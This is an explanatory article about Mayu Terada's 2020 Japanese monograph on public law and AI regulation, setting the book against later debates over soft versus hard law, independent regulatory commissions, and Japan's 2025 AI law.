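# Mayu Terada's "Public Law on Advanced Technology and Regulation" (先端技術と規制の公法学)

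## What is the book about, and how was it received?

*Public Law on Advanced Technology and Regulation* is a Japanese-language monograph by Mayu Terada (寺田麻佑), a scholar of administrative law. It examines how a state should regulate technologies that change faster than its statutes, especially artificial intelligence, and draws much of its material from telecommunications and information policy. Keiso Shobo, an academic publisher in Tokyo, published it in January 2020. Japan's National Diet Library, which lists it as Terada (2020), *先端技術と規制の公法学*, gives the title in both Japanese and English and lists 358 pages, while the national database of research grants, in NII's *TERADA Mayu*, lists 368.

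Terada was then teaching at International Christian University (ICU) in Tokyo, where she had worked since 2012. Her Hitotsubashi University staff profile, *寺田 麻佑*, dates her professorship at Hitotsubashi from September 2022 and lists research stays in Germany, at Kassel in 2009–2010 and at Saarland University in Saarbrücken in 2018, 2019 and 2022–2023.

### Public law under strain

Public law governs the state and its dealings with people, and consists chiefly of constitutional and administrative law. If a ministry withdraws a broadcaster's licence, for example, public law determines who may take that decision, on what grounds, after what hearing and subject to what court review. It does not cover a contract dispute between two broadcasters. In the book's eight-page introduction (*はじめに*), which the publisher has posted on Keisobiblio, Terada says public law limits the exercise of power to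 protect freedoms that governing power tends to invade.

A footnote there gives a fuller account from the legal scholar Takeshi Fujitani, who calls public law an ambitious and rather strained undertaking. In Fujitani's account, governing is by nature shapeless and improvised, so it easily becomes arbitrary. Public lawyers redescribe it as a set of relations between separate legal persons, a model they take from private law. This lets people argue about whether a particular act of the state was lawful, and gives individuals some protection against it.

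Public law works best when everyone can see who holds power and the holder can do what the law commands. Terada names two developments that force it to adapt: AI that may prove impossible to control, and giant platforms that gather big data and have outgrown the existing framework of the state. She covers both in a single sentence, so readers have to work out some of the reasons themselves. Ordering someone to correct an AI system would be of little use if nobody could control it. Platforms pose a different problem, because a company with users in many countries can set the terms on which people speak, trade and give up their data, but legislators designed most of the constraints of public law for governments.

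Terada adds that the platform problem is not limited to Google, Apple, Facebook and Amazon. Her example is Rikunabi, a Japanese job-hunting site that caused a scandal in August 2019, when it emerged that its operator had sold employers predictions of which students would turn down job offers. The case supports her argument by showing that Japan's difficulties go beyond getting large foreign companies to obey Japanese law. She also cites the administrative lawyer Hiroki Harada, who argues that several parties now design public institutions and carry out public tasks. If he is right, nobody can assume who the regulator is. Harada concludes that public lawyers need to rethink their theory to account for this plural system.

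### One question instead of two

Terada's thesis is that choosing regulatory tools (such as statutes, licences, guidelines or industry codes) and designing ministries and agencies are the same problem, though lawyers usually treat the two separately. She argues that the methods a state adopts cannot be separated from which administrative bodies it creates, and in which situations.

In the introduction, Terada argues that regulation is always the work of some organisation, including industry self-regulatory associations as well as government offices. When technology and social conditions change, rules have to change to stay effective, so the organisations behind them need rethinking too. Telecommunications changes so fast that Terada wants the redesign of these organisations to cover how policy is made and coordinated as well as how rules are applied.

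Suppose a government chooses guidelines over a statute to regulate delivery drones, because officials can rewrite guidelines within months. This helps only if some office has staff who notice when the guidelines are out of date and the authority to rewrite them. Without such an office, the guidelines would become outdated much as a statute would.

Terada calls the two questions *fukabun ittai* (不可分一体), inseparably one. This is stronger than saying that a tool is only as good as the body that handles it, which is hard to dispute. On her wording, any reform that changes the rules and leaves the ministries alone is unfinished. The introduction asserts this more than it argues for it, so the chapters have to supply the argument. Her conclusion, as she summarises it there, is also a little looser than the thesis. She is firm that the use of advanced technology calls for supervisory bodies and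 flexible reorganisation. But she asks for serious study, and doesn't offer a blueprint, on whether a given field needs a third-party body (one separate from both the regulated firms and the responsible ministry) and where in the state to put it.

### The general chapters and the case studies

The book has two parts. Five general chapters, two of them with supplements, set out the argument, and a series of case studies follows.

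Chapter 1 begins with the spread of AI and its dependence on big data. Terada compares regulation in Japan, the United States and the EU, examines the many different actors who now take part in making norms, and identifies a shortage of expertise inside government. One remedy she considers is the administrative commission, a Japanese executive body of several members that decides with some independence from ministers, but she argues that it will not function unless civil servants themselves become more expert. Chapter 2 examines the effect of AI on the structure of government as a whole. Terada argues that a period of transition is the time to consider an independent body that could monitor flows of information and how officials reach decisions.

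Chapter 3 focuses on telecommunications and broadcasting, using German arrangements for protecting young people from harmful media as the model for comparison. In the chapter's supplement, Terada considers how far judges should defer to an agency that exists because it knows more than they do. Terada examines the substantial evidence rule, which binds a court to an agency's findings of fact if substantial evidence supports them, and the Japanese schemes that have included the rule.

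In chapters 4 and 5, which cover regulatory tools, Terada combines binding law with soft law (guidelines and principles without legal force) and identifies areas in which humans should keep responsibility. The supplement to chapter 5 is more local and practical. Many Japanese municipalities are losing population, and Terada suggests that drone deliveries to remote districts and self-driving vehicles could help them keep functioning.

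The case studies cover radio spectrum, network neutrality (the principle that people should have fair and equal use of the internet), connected devices, data portability, online platforms, drones, air traffic control and smart cities. Terada uses drones and air traffic control, where a wrong technical judgement can bring down an aircraft, to ask how far the state can regulate matters that demand specialist knowledge.

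Terada deliberately defines AI broadly. She explains in a footnote that because the term is so hard to define, the book covers AI that may yet develop further and all the usual categories: narrow AI, built for one kind of task; general AI, which could do any kind; weak AI, a tool without understanding of its own; and strong AI, which would have a mind in something like the human sense. She supports this choice with a remark by the computer scientist Hiroshi Nakagawa, one of her co-authors on a 2018 paper about drone swarms, that even the problems of weak AI will probably exceed what technical measures can handle and will require law and other social institutions.

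The wide definition does little harm to an argument about organisations, because the case for expert supervision does not depend on which kind of system the experts will supervise. It would be less useful for deciding what a particular official may do with a particular program. Kurokawa (2023), in *「法律による行政の原理」から見た行政過程でのAI活用*, examines AI in public administration against the principle that officials must act according to law, and relies on distinctions that Terada sets aside. Software that allocates nursery places by fixed rules can show which factors decided a case, so staff can explain a refusal to the parents. By contrast, using a system that alters its own outputs as it learns begins to resemble delegating the official's power, and Kurokawa asks for corresponding caution. A legal definition, also broad, already existed when Terada wrote. Kurokawa quotes a 2016 Act on the use of public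 and private data, which describes AI-related technology as technology for artificially producing functions such as learning, inference and judgement, and for using them.

Terada knew of no other study that analysed telecommunications policy through the form of the administrative bodies in charge, and of no similar research that took up drones and air traffic control as she does. She also describes the book as distinctive for examining the same kinds of organisation repeatedly, from different angles and with basic explanations. She claims novelty for combining commissions, co-regulation (industry rules within a framework that the state sets and supervises) and judicial deference to expert agencies. All three already existed, and she draws on existing examples of each.

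### Origins in research on European telecommunications law

The repetition is partly due to how the book came about. From 2017 to 2019, Terada held a public research grant of 3.2 million yen in direct costs to study the EU's telecommunications law and the bodies that administer it. In the project's final report, *EU情報通信法制と行政組織*, Terada (2020) states that the book includes results of that research.

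The report also explains why the book discusses Europe at such length when its proposals are for Japan. EU rules such as the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) can apply directly to Japanese companies, and European technical standards influence those used elsewhere. An earlier grant, for 2014 to 2016, had paid for work on the EU's independent telecommunications agencies, but that project left out AI and connected devices, and it did not cover questions raised by Britain's vote to leave the EU. The new project was meant to fill those gaps. By the end of it, Terada was convinced that Japan could build European-style independent supervision into its own data protection and telecommunications law, which is close to her position in the book.

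The project's final report lists 36 journal articles and 51 conference presentations, many of them joint work with the lawyer Yoichiro Itakura. They cover most of the subjects of the later case studies: drone routes, audits of spectrum allocation, network neutrality and the automation of air traffic control. The book's contents, as recorded by the National Diet Library, include a list of first publications, which usually means that parts of a book have appeared before. Two headings in that record, on advanced technology and regulation and on the development of advanced technology and administrative organisation, match the main titles of articles that Terada published in 2018 and 2019, though this doesn't establish how much of the text is the same.

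*AI とガバナンス(規制)の枠組み* (Terada 2019) discusses which areas suit regulation and which do not. Terada argues that lawmakers should design for the present transition, in which AI gradually alters existing systems, rather than for an imagined society that AI already pervades. Her summary of chapter 5 is similar, but here too the resemblance alone does not show that the article was a draft of the chapter.

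### Reception

Searches turned up no review of the book, in law journals or in newspapers, and no prize for it.

Terada won two prizes in 2018, both for work that preceded this book. According to ICU's *Double awards to Associate Professor Mayu Terada for her book and article* (2018), the Telecommunications Advancement Foundation gave an encouragement prize to her previous monograph, on telecommunications law in the EU and Germany, and her article on network neutrality won an award run by the research arm of the telecommunications company KDDI. In her comments on the prizes, she said she would next work on a public-law framework for advanced technologies. She presented some of that work to other public lawyers before the book appeared, speaking on AI and the transformation of public law at the general meeting of the Japan Public Law Association in October 2019.

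The searches found only one scholarly citation of the book, in Kurokawa's January 2023 article. Kurokawa cites it as one of five works that show how much research on AI and law had accumulated in Japan. Terada's is the only one of the five that is not an edited collection. Kurokawa acknowledges the help of this earlier research in general terms but does not evaluate any of the five works.

The particular idea of Terada's that Kurokawa takes up comes from the 2019 article, which worries that widespread AI could lead to a society that no longer presupposes people who act on their own initiative, although existing law is built around such people. Kurokawa does not discuss the thesis about organisations, even where it would have been relevant. He argues that the division of government into separate departments, which reformers generally regard as a defect, has helped to protect individual freedom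 by keeping personal data in separate hands, and that digital integration puts this protection at risk. This argument connects the structure of the administration to the liberty of the citizen, much as Terada wants public lawyers to do, but Kurokawa develops it without reference to her book.

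## Which regulatory tools does it recommend while a technology is still uncertain?

For AI as it stood in 2020, Terada recommends starting with guidelines and principles, and legislating once lawmakers know which matters suit a statute, because AI was still changing the systems people put it into. She also sets two limits that are harder to reconcile with this flexibility. Humans must keep some decisions for themselves, and the Diet, Japan's parliament, should debate basic policy even while the risks are unclear.

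### Rules for a transition

In the introduction's summary of chapter 5, Terada expects a mixture of state bodies and private organisations to regulate AI. While companies are still developing AI and finding uses for it, she wants a framework that relies mainly on guidelines and principles, with lawmakers examining what legislation would be useful for. She thinks regulation may be better in fields where people should remain responsible and AI should not replace them.

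Terada's 2019 article argues that the framework has to cover fields where AI cannot quickly replace the existing system but may change it later. For example, software in a hospital might suggest diagnoses that a doctor then approves. A statute for hospitals without doctors would apply to no existing hospital. A statute that fixed the current division of labour between doctors and software might be wrong within a few years, whereas officials can reissue a guideline when that division changes.

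Terada does not name a sign, in the introduction or the article's abstract, that would tell lawmakers when a transition is over. This is the weak point, because without such a sign they can put off a statute for as long as the technology keeps changing.

### The four tools

Terada works with four kinds of rule: soft law, hard law, self-regulation and co-regulation. Soft and hard law differ in what makes people comply. According to Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, soft law relies on voluntary compliance, social norms and reputation, while hard law relies on legal penalties. Self-regulation and co-regulation differ in how much the state takes part. Because these are separate distinctions, an industry code can be both self-regulation and soft law.

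| Tool | Who writes the rule | Who enforces it | What happens on breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-regulation | An industry association or a company | The same association or company | A warning, expulsion or bad publicity |
| Co-regulation | Industry, within a framework that the state sets | Industry, under state supervision | An industry sanction, with the state able to step in |
| Soft law | Ministries, expert panels, international or private bodies | Nobody can compel compliance, though officials, customers and the press may press for it | Damage to reputation, but no legal penalty |
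| Hard law | The Diet, and ministries using powers that it delegates | Agencies and courts | Orders, fines, loss of a licence or liability |

Terada looks to self-regulation and co-regulation partly because the government is short of expertise and companies hold much of the relevant knowledge. Soft law suits the transition because it commits nobody for long. She turns to hard law to protect areas that should stay with people. In Chapter 4, she argues that AI rules need coordination both within Japan and with other countries, so the legal framework should be governed as a whole rather than rule by rule.

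She says little there about the merits of each tool. Okada's (2023) paper for the government's AI Strategy Council, *法制度の観点を中心とした論点整理ペーパー*, gives a fuller account. Okada calls the choice between hard and soft law unproductive. A well-made statute protects individuals and lets businesses predict what the state will demand of them, but in a fast-changing field it easily goes out of date and can hold back innovation. This supports Terada's mixed approach. It also points to a benefit of hard law that an argument based on timing tends to miss, since companies may need predictability most while a technology is uncertain.

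### What people must keep deciding

Terada argues that when society uses AI, humans should keep part of the judgement, in a way that guarantees that the constitutional rights people now have are not harmed. A guideline is poorly suited to guaranteeing this because it isn't binding. For example, a city might use software to decide who loses a welfare benefit, under a guideline that tells staff to review every refusal. If the staff stop reviewing, a claimant has to argue from the benefits statute or the constitution. A statute requiring human review would make the claimant's case much simpler. Keeping humans involved in this way therefore seems to call for hard law, at least where the state itself is using the AI.

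Terada's argument about the Diet is also in tension with her preference for soft law. She accepts that nobody can fully predict the risks, but she still wants the Diet to debate basic policy without waiting, because the content of regulation may determine what technology Japan ends up with and so affect how people live. In her argument about the transition, however, uncertainty is the main reason to hold back from legislating. Ministries and expert panels can also write soft-law guidelines without a vote in the Diet.

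The two positions are compatible if a debate on basic policy need not produce detailed legislation. The Diet could settle the aims and which decisions must stay with humans, and leave the rest to guidelines. Japan's 2025 AI law roughly takes this form. According to *日本の AI 法制* (One Asia Lawyers Group, 2026), it has 28 articles and no penalties, and guidelines fill in the detail. But most of the choices that affect companies and users are then still made in the guidelines. If Terada is right that the content of regulation shapes the country's technology, the debate she asks for would leave out much of that content.

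### Sorting the areas

In the abstract of the 2019 article, Terada distinguishes two reasons for treating an area with care. The first is that AI may be unable to take over a task, as she thinks is true of air traffic control for now. That can change, so rules based on it need regular revision. The second is that people may have to answer for a task however good the software becomes. This is a matter of principle, and Terada expects it to last. In the abstract she wants regulation to protect the sectors that AI should not take over, while in the book's introduction she says only that regulating them may sometimes be better.

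The distinction is useful, but an official can't use it to decide which tasks belong where. The only criterion Terada offers in the introduction is damage to constitutional rights. It gives a fairly clear answer for criminal sentencing or the welfare case above, but it helps much less with the questions that the Japanese government took up on November 24, 2026, when an expert panel first met at the Digital Agency. According to 日本時事新聞's *AIが予算超えの注文をしたら誰の責任か* (2026), the panel will consider how far AI may do work that the law reserves for licensed people, and who is liable for contracts that AI agents make. These are practical forms of Terada's question about human responsibility. But it is hard to name a constitutional right that software would damage by preparing a client's tax return, where the dispute is about competence and who pays for mistakes.

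One test that is easier to apply is risk. Ogawa (2024), in *AI 規制に対する日本の事業者と市民の考え方に関する調査から考える今後の展望*, interviewed Japanese companies and questioned citizens through group interviews and a survey. Both groups widely accepted that rules should get stricter in proportion to risk. Another test is whether voluntary measures have proved insufficient. A February 2025 interim report from the government's AI Strategy Council and study group allowed new regulation only in that case, as JD Supra's *Japan’s Approach to AI Regulation in 2025* explains. This test gives lawmakers the stopping point that the argument about the transition lacks, though somebody still has to decide when a voluntary measure has failed.

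### Soft law that works like hard law

Terada objected to sorting by risk in October 2022, when a study group of the communications ministry discussed the EU's AI bill. The bill divided AI systems into four levels of risk, from those it would ban to those it would barely regulate. In her written remarks, *三部裕幸先生のご発表へのコメント*, Terada (2022) warned that where the EU drew the lines could greatly affect Japanese industry. She also asked who would draw them, because the substance of the rules could differ between countries if the European Commission left the judgement to member states. These objections are fair, but they apply equally to a scheme that sorts areas by human responsibility.

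Her main point was that soft law in Japan has at times functioned like hard law, and that Japan should do more to make this known abroad. As evidence, she cited the outstanding effect of *jishuku* (voluntary restraint) and *yōsei* (official requests). She gave no example, but both words were widely used in Japan during the pandemic, when the authorities asked people to stay at home and businesses to close. She attributed the effect to a difference in legal culture that outsiders may find hard to understand. She inferred from this that stricter regulation in Japan might go too far. If companies already treat a request as an order, an actual order with penalties could make them stop doing things that nobody meant to forbid.

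The International Bar Association's *Japan’s emerging framework for responsible AI* also refers to a Japanese administrative tradition of favoring "regulation by guidance" over punishment. Yoshinaga (2025), in *Japan’s Hybrid Approach to AI Governance*, argues that a mixture of soft and hard law works well in the country's legal and cultural setting. These accounts make Terada's claim plausible, but they don't measure how often companies follow AI guidelines. Success in getting restaurants to close early is weak evidence that software firms will comply, because their customers usually cannot see whether they do.

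The claim also poses a problem for public lawyers, because if a request binds people in practice, the state is exercising power over them without the vote, hearing or court review that would normally accompany a binding rule. In her introduction, Terada presents public law as the means of limiting such power. The more effectively soft law replaces statute, the more it needs a statute's safeguards, but Terada does not address this in her short notes from 2022.

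Terada was responding to the lawyer Hiroyuki Sanbe, who drew attention to Japan's isolation. Four months later, in slides for a business association titled *EU・米国・中国におけるAI規制の動きとIT企業に求められる対応*, Sanbe (2023) pointed out that the EU, the United States and Canada all had similar AI bills. Some people in Japan had been urging the EU to adopt soft law, and Sanbe asked whether Japan meant to go its own way. Terada had answered in 2022 that even if Japan did legislate, it would have to explain to the EU how different its thinking was, for instance on how much facial recognition people will tolerate.

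### Shinpo's case for a statutory basis

Fumio Shinpo, a professor at Keio University, offers the most developed alternative. In *AI 規正論*, published in the communications ministry's journal, Shinpo (2023) calls on Japan to abandon the "avoidance of legal regulation". The title replaces the usual word for regulation, *kisei* (規制), with a homophone (規正) that means bringing something into a fair state through rules.

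Shinpo finds the avoidance understandable, since it kept Japan in step with the United States and guidelines were probably all that government panels could agree on. But when the OECD adopted AI principles in May 2019 that included Japanese proposals, there was a sense of achievement in Japan and work on actual regulation stalled. Terada's book came out eight months later. In its 2021 guidelines, the economy ministry conceded that companies might have too little incentive to use a non-binding document. Shinpo adds that only companies that already care about the subject and can spare the staff follow such guidelines.

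The alternative is conformity assessment, which states already use for product safety. A statute would define which AI systems the scheme covers. Technical standards would specify what the makers of those systems must do, and an assessor would check whether they had done it. Systems that passed would carry a mark, and the statute would bar companies from selling a covered system without one. Shinpo therefore calls the standards "de facto mandatory", though experts would write and update their technical content. Japan has a comparable mark for electrical goods, but it covers products, and many AI systems are services. Shinpo therefore also considers a new AI statute, or a new mark under the law on industrial standards. The principles in existing guidelines could become an annex to the standard. A new commission would run the certification.

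This is also a mixture of hard and soft law, and it shows how reserving a decision for humans could become a checkable rule. Shinpo reproduces a draft EU request for standards on identifying people remotely, for example by their faces. It would require safeguards so that users do not act on a match until at least two people have separately confirmed it. An assessor can test for these safeguards, but not for a general principle that humans should stay responsible.

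Terada's best reply is about timing, since a statute in August 2023 would have tied companies to requirements that experts had yet to finish. By Shinpo's count, the international committee on AI standards had by then published 20 standards and was still working on 32 more. Even the EU's drafters exempted aircraft, cars and drones from the duties for high-risk AI and left them for later review, although Shinpo considers these the fields where AI has the most promise. Shinpo also describes Japanese companies as so law-abiding that they would faithfully follow a foreign scheme, which is close to Terada's reason for fearing that strict rules would go too far.

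Shinpo's strongest reply is that binding rules are coming whatever Japan decides. A Japanese company that wants to sell high-risk AI in Europe must meet European standards, so Japan's choice is whether to help write those standards. In 2022 Terada wondered whether companies could make one version for the EU and another for everyone else. Some could, but they would bear the cost of two products. Shinpo's reply is less convincing as a case for separate Japanese standards, because Shinpo admits that international standards will probably arrive first and that Japan would then adopt them. Shinpo also admits that other countries might object to a compulsory Japanese check as a trade barrier.

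Shinpo's evidence is better than Terada's on whether guidelines reach the companies that most need them, because it includes the economy ministry's admission about its own guidelines. Terada's caution about fixing requirements early is a good reason to keep technical detail out of a statute, but a weaker reason to have no statute at all, because Shinpo's scheme leaves that detail to standards that experts can revise.

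Terada later returned to the question of mixing the tools in a December 2024 talk in Hiroshima on Japan's AI regulation, subtitled as a search for a legal system that combines soft and hard law. Her 2024 fiscal year report on a generative AI project, *トラスト可能な生成AIと法制度およびAIガバナンス体制の構築の研究*, lists the talk's title without a summary. The project's plans include a checklist for users and a study of whether to set up a body to assess risks, and of that body's legal framework. Terada concludes in the report, from recent changes to South Korean law, that legal systems need to respond quickly, a slightly more urgent position than the book's.

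The Japanese government has also moved towards binding rules. On November 11, 2026, a Cabinet Office working group considered a draft that would require providers of AI above a certain performance level to take safety measures and report to the state. Officials could issue recommendations, and then orders backed by penalties, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直し、高性能AIに安全確保の義務と罰則付き命令を検討 政府の作業部会が素案* (2026). The draft selects systems by capability, whereas Terada asks which decisions people should keep.

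## Who should regulate, and why does the book favour independent bodies?

Terada favours giving some technology regulation to bodies that ministers cannot direct. She offers four reasons in the first three chapters: ministries lack technical expertise, regulating speech calls for political neutrality, many parties need open coordination, and somebody should monitor how the state itself handles information and makes decisions. The points about neutrality and monitoring support independence. The need for expertise and coordination is a good reason to reorganise the government, but it doesn't require independent bodies, because a ministry or the cabinet could supply both.

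Terada's support for an independent regulator varies. In *Administrative Organizations and the Development of Advanced Technology* (2019), an article about online platforms and AI, she concluded that one "will be necessary". Six months later, in the book, she asked only for serious study of the question.

### What each reason supports

In chapter 1, Terada treats an administrative commission as one way for the government to acquire expertise, but a government can employ experts without making them independent. The Japan Meteorological Agency, for example, employs many scientists and is part of the transport ministry. Independence matters when a minister might want the experts to reach a different answer, for instance if an honest estimate of accident risk would delay a project the minister has promised.

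Neutrality is a stronger reason for independence. In chapter 3, Terada argues that broadcasting regulators have to be politically neutral because broadcasting is closely tied to free expression and influences elections. In Japan the communications minister licenses broadcasters, which gives a member of the government power over companies that report on the government. Editors may become cautious even if no minister abuses that power. The same worry applies to AI that ranks news or removes posts, but hardly to AI that plans delivery routes.

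The need for coordination, which Terada also discusses in chapter 3, is a reason against independent bodies. Ministries follow the cabinet because it can settle their disputes, whereas an outside body has to persuade them unless a statute gives it power over them. The constitutional lawyer Masahiro Sogabe interprets the constitution as putting the cabinet in a position to coordinate the whole executive, including its independent parts. Terada also wants coordination to be open, but that doesn't require an independent body, since any ministry can publish drafts and minutes.

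Even so, Sogabe's *公正取引委員会の合憲性について* (2013) lists coordination among many agencies as an accepted reason for creating a commission. The list also includes neutrality, fair decisions based on expert knowledge, careful trial-like procedures, and the representation of opposing interests. Three of Terada's reasons are therefore conventional in Japanese public law.

Her proposal in chapter 2 for a body to monitor the state itself is more unusual. Such a body can't easily check ministers if it takes orders from them. The need for it is also likely to grow. In *行政通則法的観点からのAI利活用調査研究会 中間整理* (2025), a study group at the communications ministry expects the government to use AI to save labour as staff become scarce. Around 2040, Japan will have about half as many people in their early twenties as in the large generation then passing 65.

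*独立行政委員会の中立性と独立性* (Kurono 2020) makes a constitutional argument that fits this proposal. In a parliamentary system, a prime minister who leads the majority party controls the legislature as well as the executive, and Japanese reforms since the 1990s have strengthened the prime minister's position. Judges can stop unlawful acts but are reluctant to interfere with policy. Kurono therefore sees independent commissions as one of the checks on a strong prime minister.

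### How a commission differs from a ministry

A minister gives orders to a ministry's officials and answers for them in the Diet, but no minister can tell a commission's members how to decide a case. Sogabe's example is the Fair Trade Commission, which enforces competition law. The prime minister appoints its chair and members with the consent of both houses of the Diet, but has almost no discretion to dismiss them. The cabinet still draws up the commission's budget, and the commission cannot submit bills. Independence is therefore a matter of degree, and Sogabe notes that prosecutors and advisory councils also have some.

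The Personal Information Protection Commission, set up in 2016, is the existing body closest to Terada's subject. The prime minister appoints its chair and eight members in the same way. It supervises how companies use personal data and, since a reform in 2021, how ministries and local governments use it. In August 2019 it issued its first formal recommendation, to the operator of Rikunabi, the job-hunting site that Terada cites. If a company ignores a recommendation, the commission can issue a binding order. It cannot give such orders to a ministry, so it is only a partial version of the monitor that Terada describes in chapter 2.

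Terada warns that a commission will not function unless civil servants become more expert. The Fair Trade Commission, for example, is staffed by ordinary civil servants under the usual personnel rules, as Sogabe explains. Japanese ministries commonly move career officials to new posts every two or three years. A new AI commission that borrowed its staff from those ministries would start with generalists and lose each of them about when they had learned the subject. Longer postings and specialist recruitment might help more than a new legal status. Terada had worked on this problem earlier, and her 2020 grant report lists a 2017 article on civil service reform and the organisation of government.

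### Germany's model for protecting minors

The German system that Terada uses as her model in chapter 3 is a form of co-regulation, in which a separate public body supervises the industry's own checks.

The German states set the standards by treaty. According to FSM, a non-profit self-regulation association for digital media providers, the treaty took effect in April 2003 and covers both broadcasting and online media. FSM says its tasks include advising companies, parents and teachers on protecting minors online. Under the *Interstate Treaty on the protection of minors* (2007), such associations can apply for official recognition and then check their own members' content.

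The Commission for the Protection of Minors in the Media (KJM) decides which associations qualify. It also monitors content, drawing on law and research in education and psychology, as die medienanstalten's *Protection of Minors in the Media* explains. Its twelve members come from the states' media authorities and public youth authorities, so it is not completely separate from government.

Suppose a video site that belongs to a recognised association shows a violent clip without an age check. If the KJM suspects a breach, it normally has to refer the case to the association first. If the association clears the clip, the KJM can act against the site only if that decision exceeded the margin of judgement the law allows. The KJM can act directly against companies outside any recognised association, and against the most serious kinds of content.

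Companies therefore have a reason to join, and more checking gets done than the state's own staff could do. Terada uses the German arrangements to show that Japan could have an independent third-party body for telecommunications and broadcasting. The German example is a good precedent for broadcasting but a less certain one for AI. German reviewers had been rating films for half a century before the treaty, so the associations inherited fairly settled ideas of what harms a child. In 2020 nobody had comparable experience judging whether an AI system was safe enough to release.

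### When judges must accept an agency's facts

Terada adds a supplement on the substantial evidence rule because an expert regulator would achieve less if judges reopened every technical question. A Japanese court reviewing an official decision normally finds the facts itself and can hear new evidence. Under the rule, the court must accept the agency's well-supported findings, but it still decides what the law means and whether the agency followed it.

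The best-known example was in the Antimonopoly Act, which applied the rule to findings by the Fair Trade Commission. A company could bring new evidence to court only in limited circumstances, for example if the commission had no good reason for refusing to examine it. The justification was that the commission had already held a hearing much like a trial. In 2013 the Diet removed both the hearings and the rule from the Act.

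Two other statutes still contain it. The Radio Act applies it to facts that the Radio Regulatory Council finds when hearing objections to decisions about radio licences. A 1950 statute on land use applies it to the Environmental Dispute Coordination Commission, which hears appeals over mining and quarrying permits. In a 2003 briefing for a panel on administrative litigation, the commission's secretariat counted 14 statutes that allowed such appeals. The commission's work needs neutrality and technical knowledge, because mines compete with farms, forests and water supplies for the same land.

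A mining dispute that reached the Supreme Court illustrates what judges can still review. The mine's opponents relied on an expert's assessment that digging away the southern half of a rocky hill would destroy the residents' only source of water. The commission then in charge argued that the lower court had largely ignored official supervision of mining and the possibility of substitute facilities. The Supreme Court dismissed the commission's appeal. If the danger was foreseeable, the commission had to show concretely how the danger could be prevented, or consider leaving part of the area out of the permit.

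Under the substantial evidence rule, a court would have to accept a well-supported finding about how water flows under the hill, but the commission would still have to deal with the danger to the residents. The same division could work for AI, with a commission finding how often a system fails and judges asking whether the commission took those failures seriously. But a finding about software can go out of date within months, so the commission would need some way to reopen its findings. Otherwise, a court that had to rely on old test results might uphold a mistake.

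### The case against independent bodies

Article 65 of the constitution vests executive power in the cabinet, and Article 66 makes the cabinet answerable to the Diet for how it uses that power. The constitutional objection to independent commissions, as Sogabe explains, is that they are outside this chain of accountability, so voters have no obvious way to hold them responsible. The usual textual reply is that Article 65 does not reserve all executive power for the cabinet. Article 41 calls the Diet the "sole" law-making organ and Article 76 gives the courts the "whole" judicial power, but Article 65 has no such word. Another reply is that the cabinet appoints a commission's members and prepares its budget. Kurono recounts the constitutional scholar Toshiyoshi Miyazawa's 1955 answer to this second reply, which was that the cabinet does much the same for the courts, yet nobody thinks judges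 work under the cabinet.

Most scholars also argue that the Diet can supply the missing control, for example by approving appointments. Sogabe finds this argument incomplete, because a commission may also need protection from party politics in the Diet. He provisionally prefers to distinguish political direction, which must stay with the cabinet, from applying statutes, which an independent body can do. The two are hard to separate, but Kurono reports that hardly any constitutional scholar now considers commissions unconstitutional.

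Sogabe's distinction is awkward for Terada because she wants her redesign of government to include policymaking as well as enforcement. It would be fairly easy to defend a commission that tests AI systems against a statute, but not one that decides what kind of AI industry Japan should have. Terada also insists that the Diet debate basic policy, which could resolve the problem if the commission's job begins after that debate has settled the aims.

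Another objection is that Japan has already tried an independent regulator in Terada's own field and given it up. By Kurono's lists, the national government had 23 commissions in 1951, including one for radio. A year later it had 11, and the radio commission was gone. Shigeru Yoshida's cabinet had started cutting them back as the Allied occupation neared its end. Of the commissions that regulated the economy, only the Fair Trade Commission survived.

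This is weak evidence that the radio commission had failed. The occupation authorities had pushed commissions on reluctant Japanese officials, who lost power to the new bodies and thought they conflicted with cabinet responsibility. Expert review of radio licences also continued. In a later case, two applicants competed for one frequency, and the minister rejected the loser's objection on the basis of a decision that the Radio Regulatory Council had drafted. The Supreme Court held that if a court annulled that rejection, the minister would have to ask the council to compare the applications again.

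Japan has also returned to commissions, with new ones for transport safety in 2008, nuclear safety in 2012 and personal data in 2016. The events of 1952 are more troubling for Kurono's argument about checks on the prime minister, because a leader strong enough to need such a check may also have the votes to abolish it.

The remaining objection is that specialist regulators may come to serve the industry they regulate. The American political scientist Marver Bernstein made this argument in *Regulating Business by Independent Commission* (1955), which described commissions that start out vigorous and gradually come to protect the companies they supervise. AI companies hold much of the information a regulator would need and employ many of the people it would want to hire, so Terada's preference for expert regulators could increase this risk.

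Industries can also capture the ministries that regulate them. In 2012, the Diet's inquiry into the Fukushima disaster concluded that power companies had captured Japan's nuclear regulators, the main one being an agency inside the economy ministry. Japan replaced that agency with an independent commission, the Nuclear Regulation Authority. But independence from ministers does not guarantee independence from industry, so an AI commission would need its own testing capacity and limits on staff moving to and from the companies it supervises. Terada's idea of a third-party body, separate from both the firms and the ministry, is the right aim, but the book's introduction doesn't explain how to achieve it.

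### What Japan built instead

The AI law of 2025 created a coordinating body under the prime minister. The Cabinet Office's December 2024 outline of the bill began its list of principles with keeping the ability to develop AI in Japan and making the industry more competitive, and put transparency and proper use later. A January 2025 explanation of the draft had separate articles on the duties of the state, local governments, research bodies, businesses and the public.

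The law took full effect in September 2025. It placed an AI Strategy Headquarters inside the cabinet, with the prime minister as its head and all other ministers as members. The headquarters prepares a national plan, and the cabinet adopted the first one in December 2025. The state can analyse cases in which misuse of AI has harmed people's rights, and then give companies guidance and advice. Companies have a duty to cooperate, but officials cannot issue binding orders.

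This arrangement probably meets Terada's demand for coordination better than a commission would. The AI Safety Institute, which the government set up in 2024 inside an agency of the economy ministry, provides some technical expertise. It studies how to evaluate AI systems but is not a regulator. Neither the institute nor the committee of ministers provides the political neutrality that Terada wants for speech, and the committee cannot independently monitor what ministers do. The law therefore departs widely from the book on independence but only slightly on the choice of tools, since it relies on guidelines much as Terada recommended.

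Her thesis that tools and organisations belong together helps to explain the combination. A headquarters that only plans, coordinates and advises has less need of independence than one that punishes. The Cabinet Office draft of November 2026 would increase that need, because it would let officials back orders to AI providers with penalties. If the ministers who promote the AI industry also controlled those orders, they would have a reason to be lenient with favoured companies. Shinpo's proposed commission would take certification away from those ministers. It would also be one answer to Terada's 2022 question about who would judge the risk under the EU's bill.

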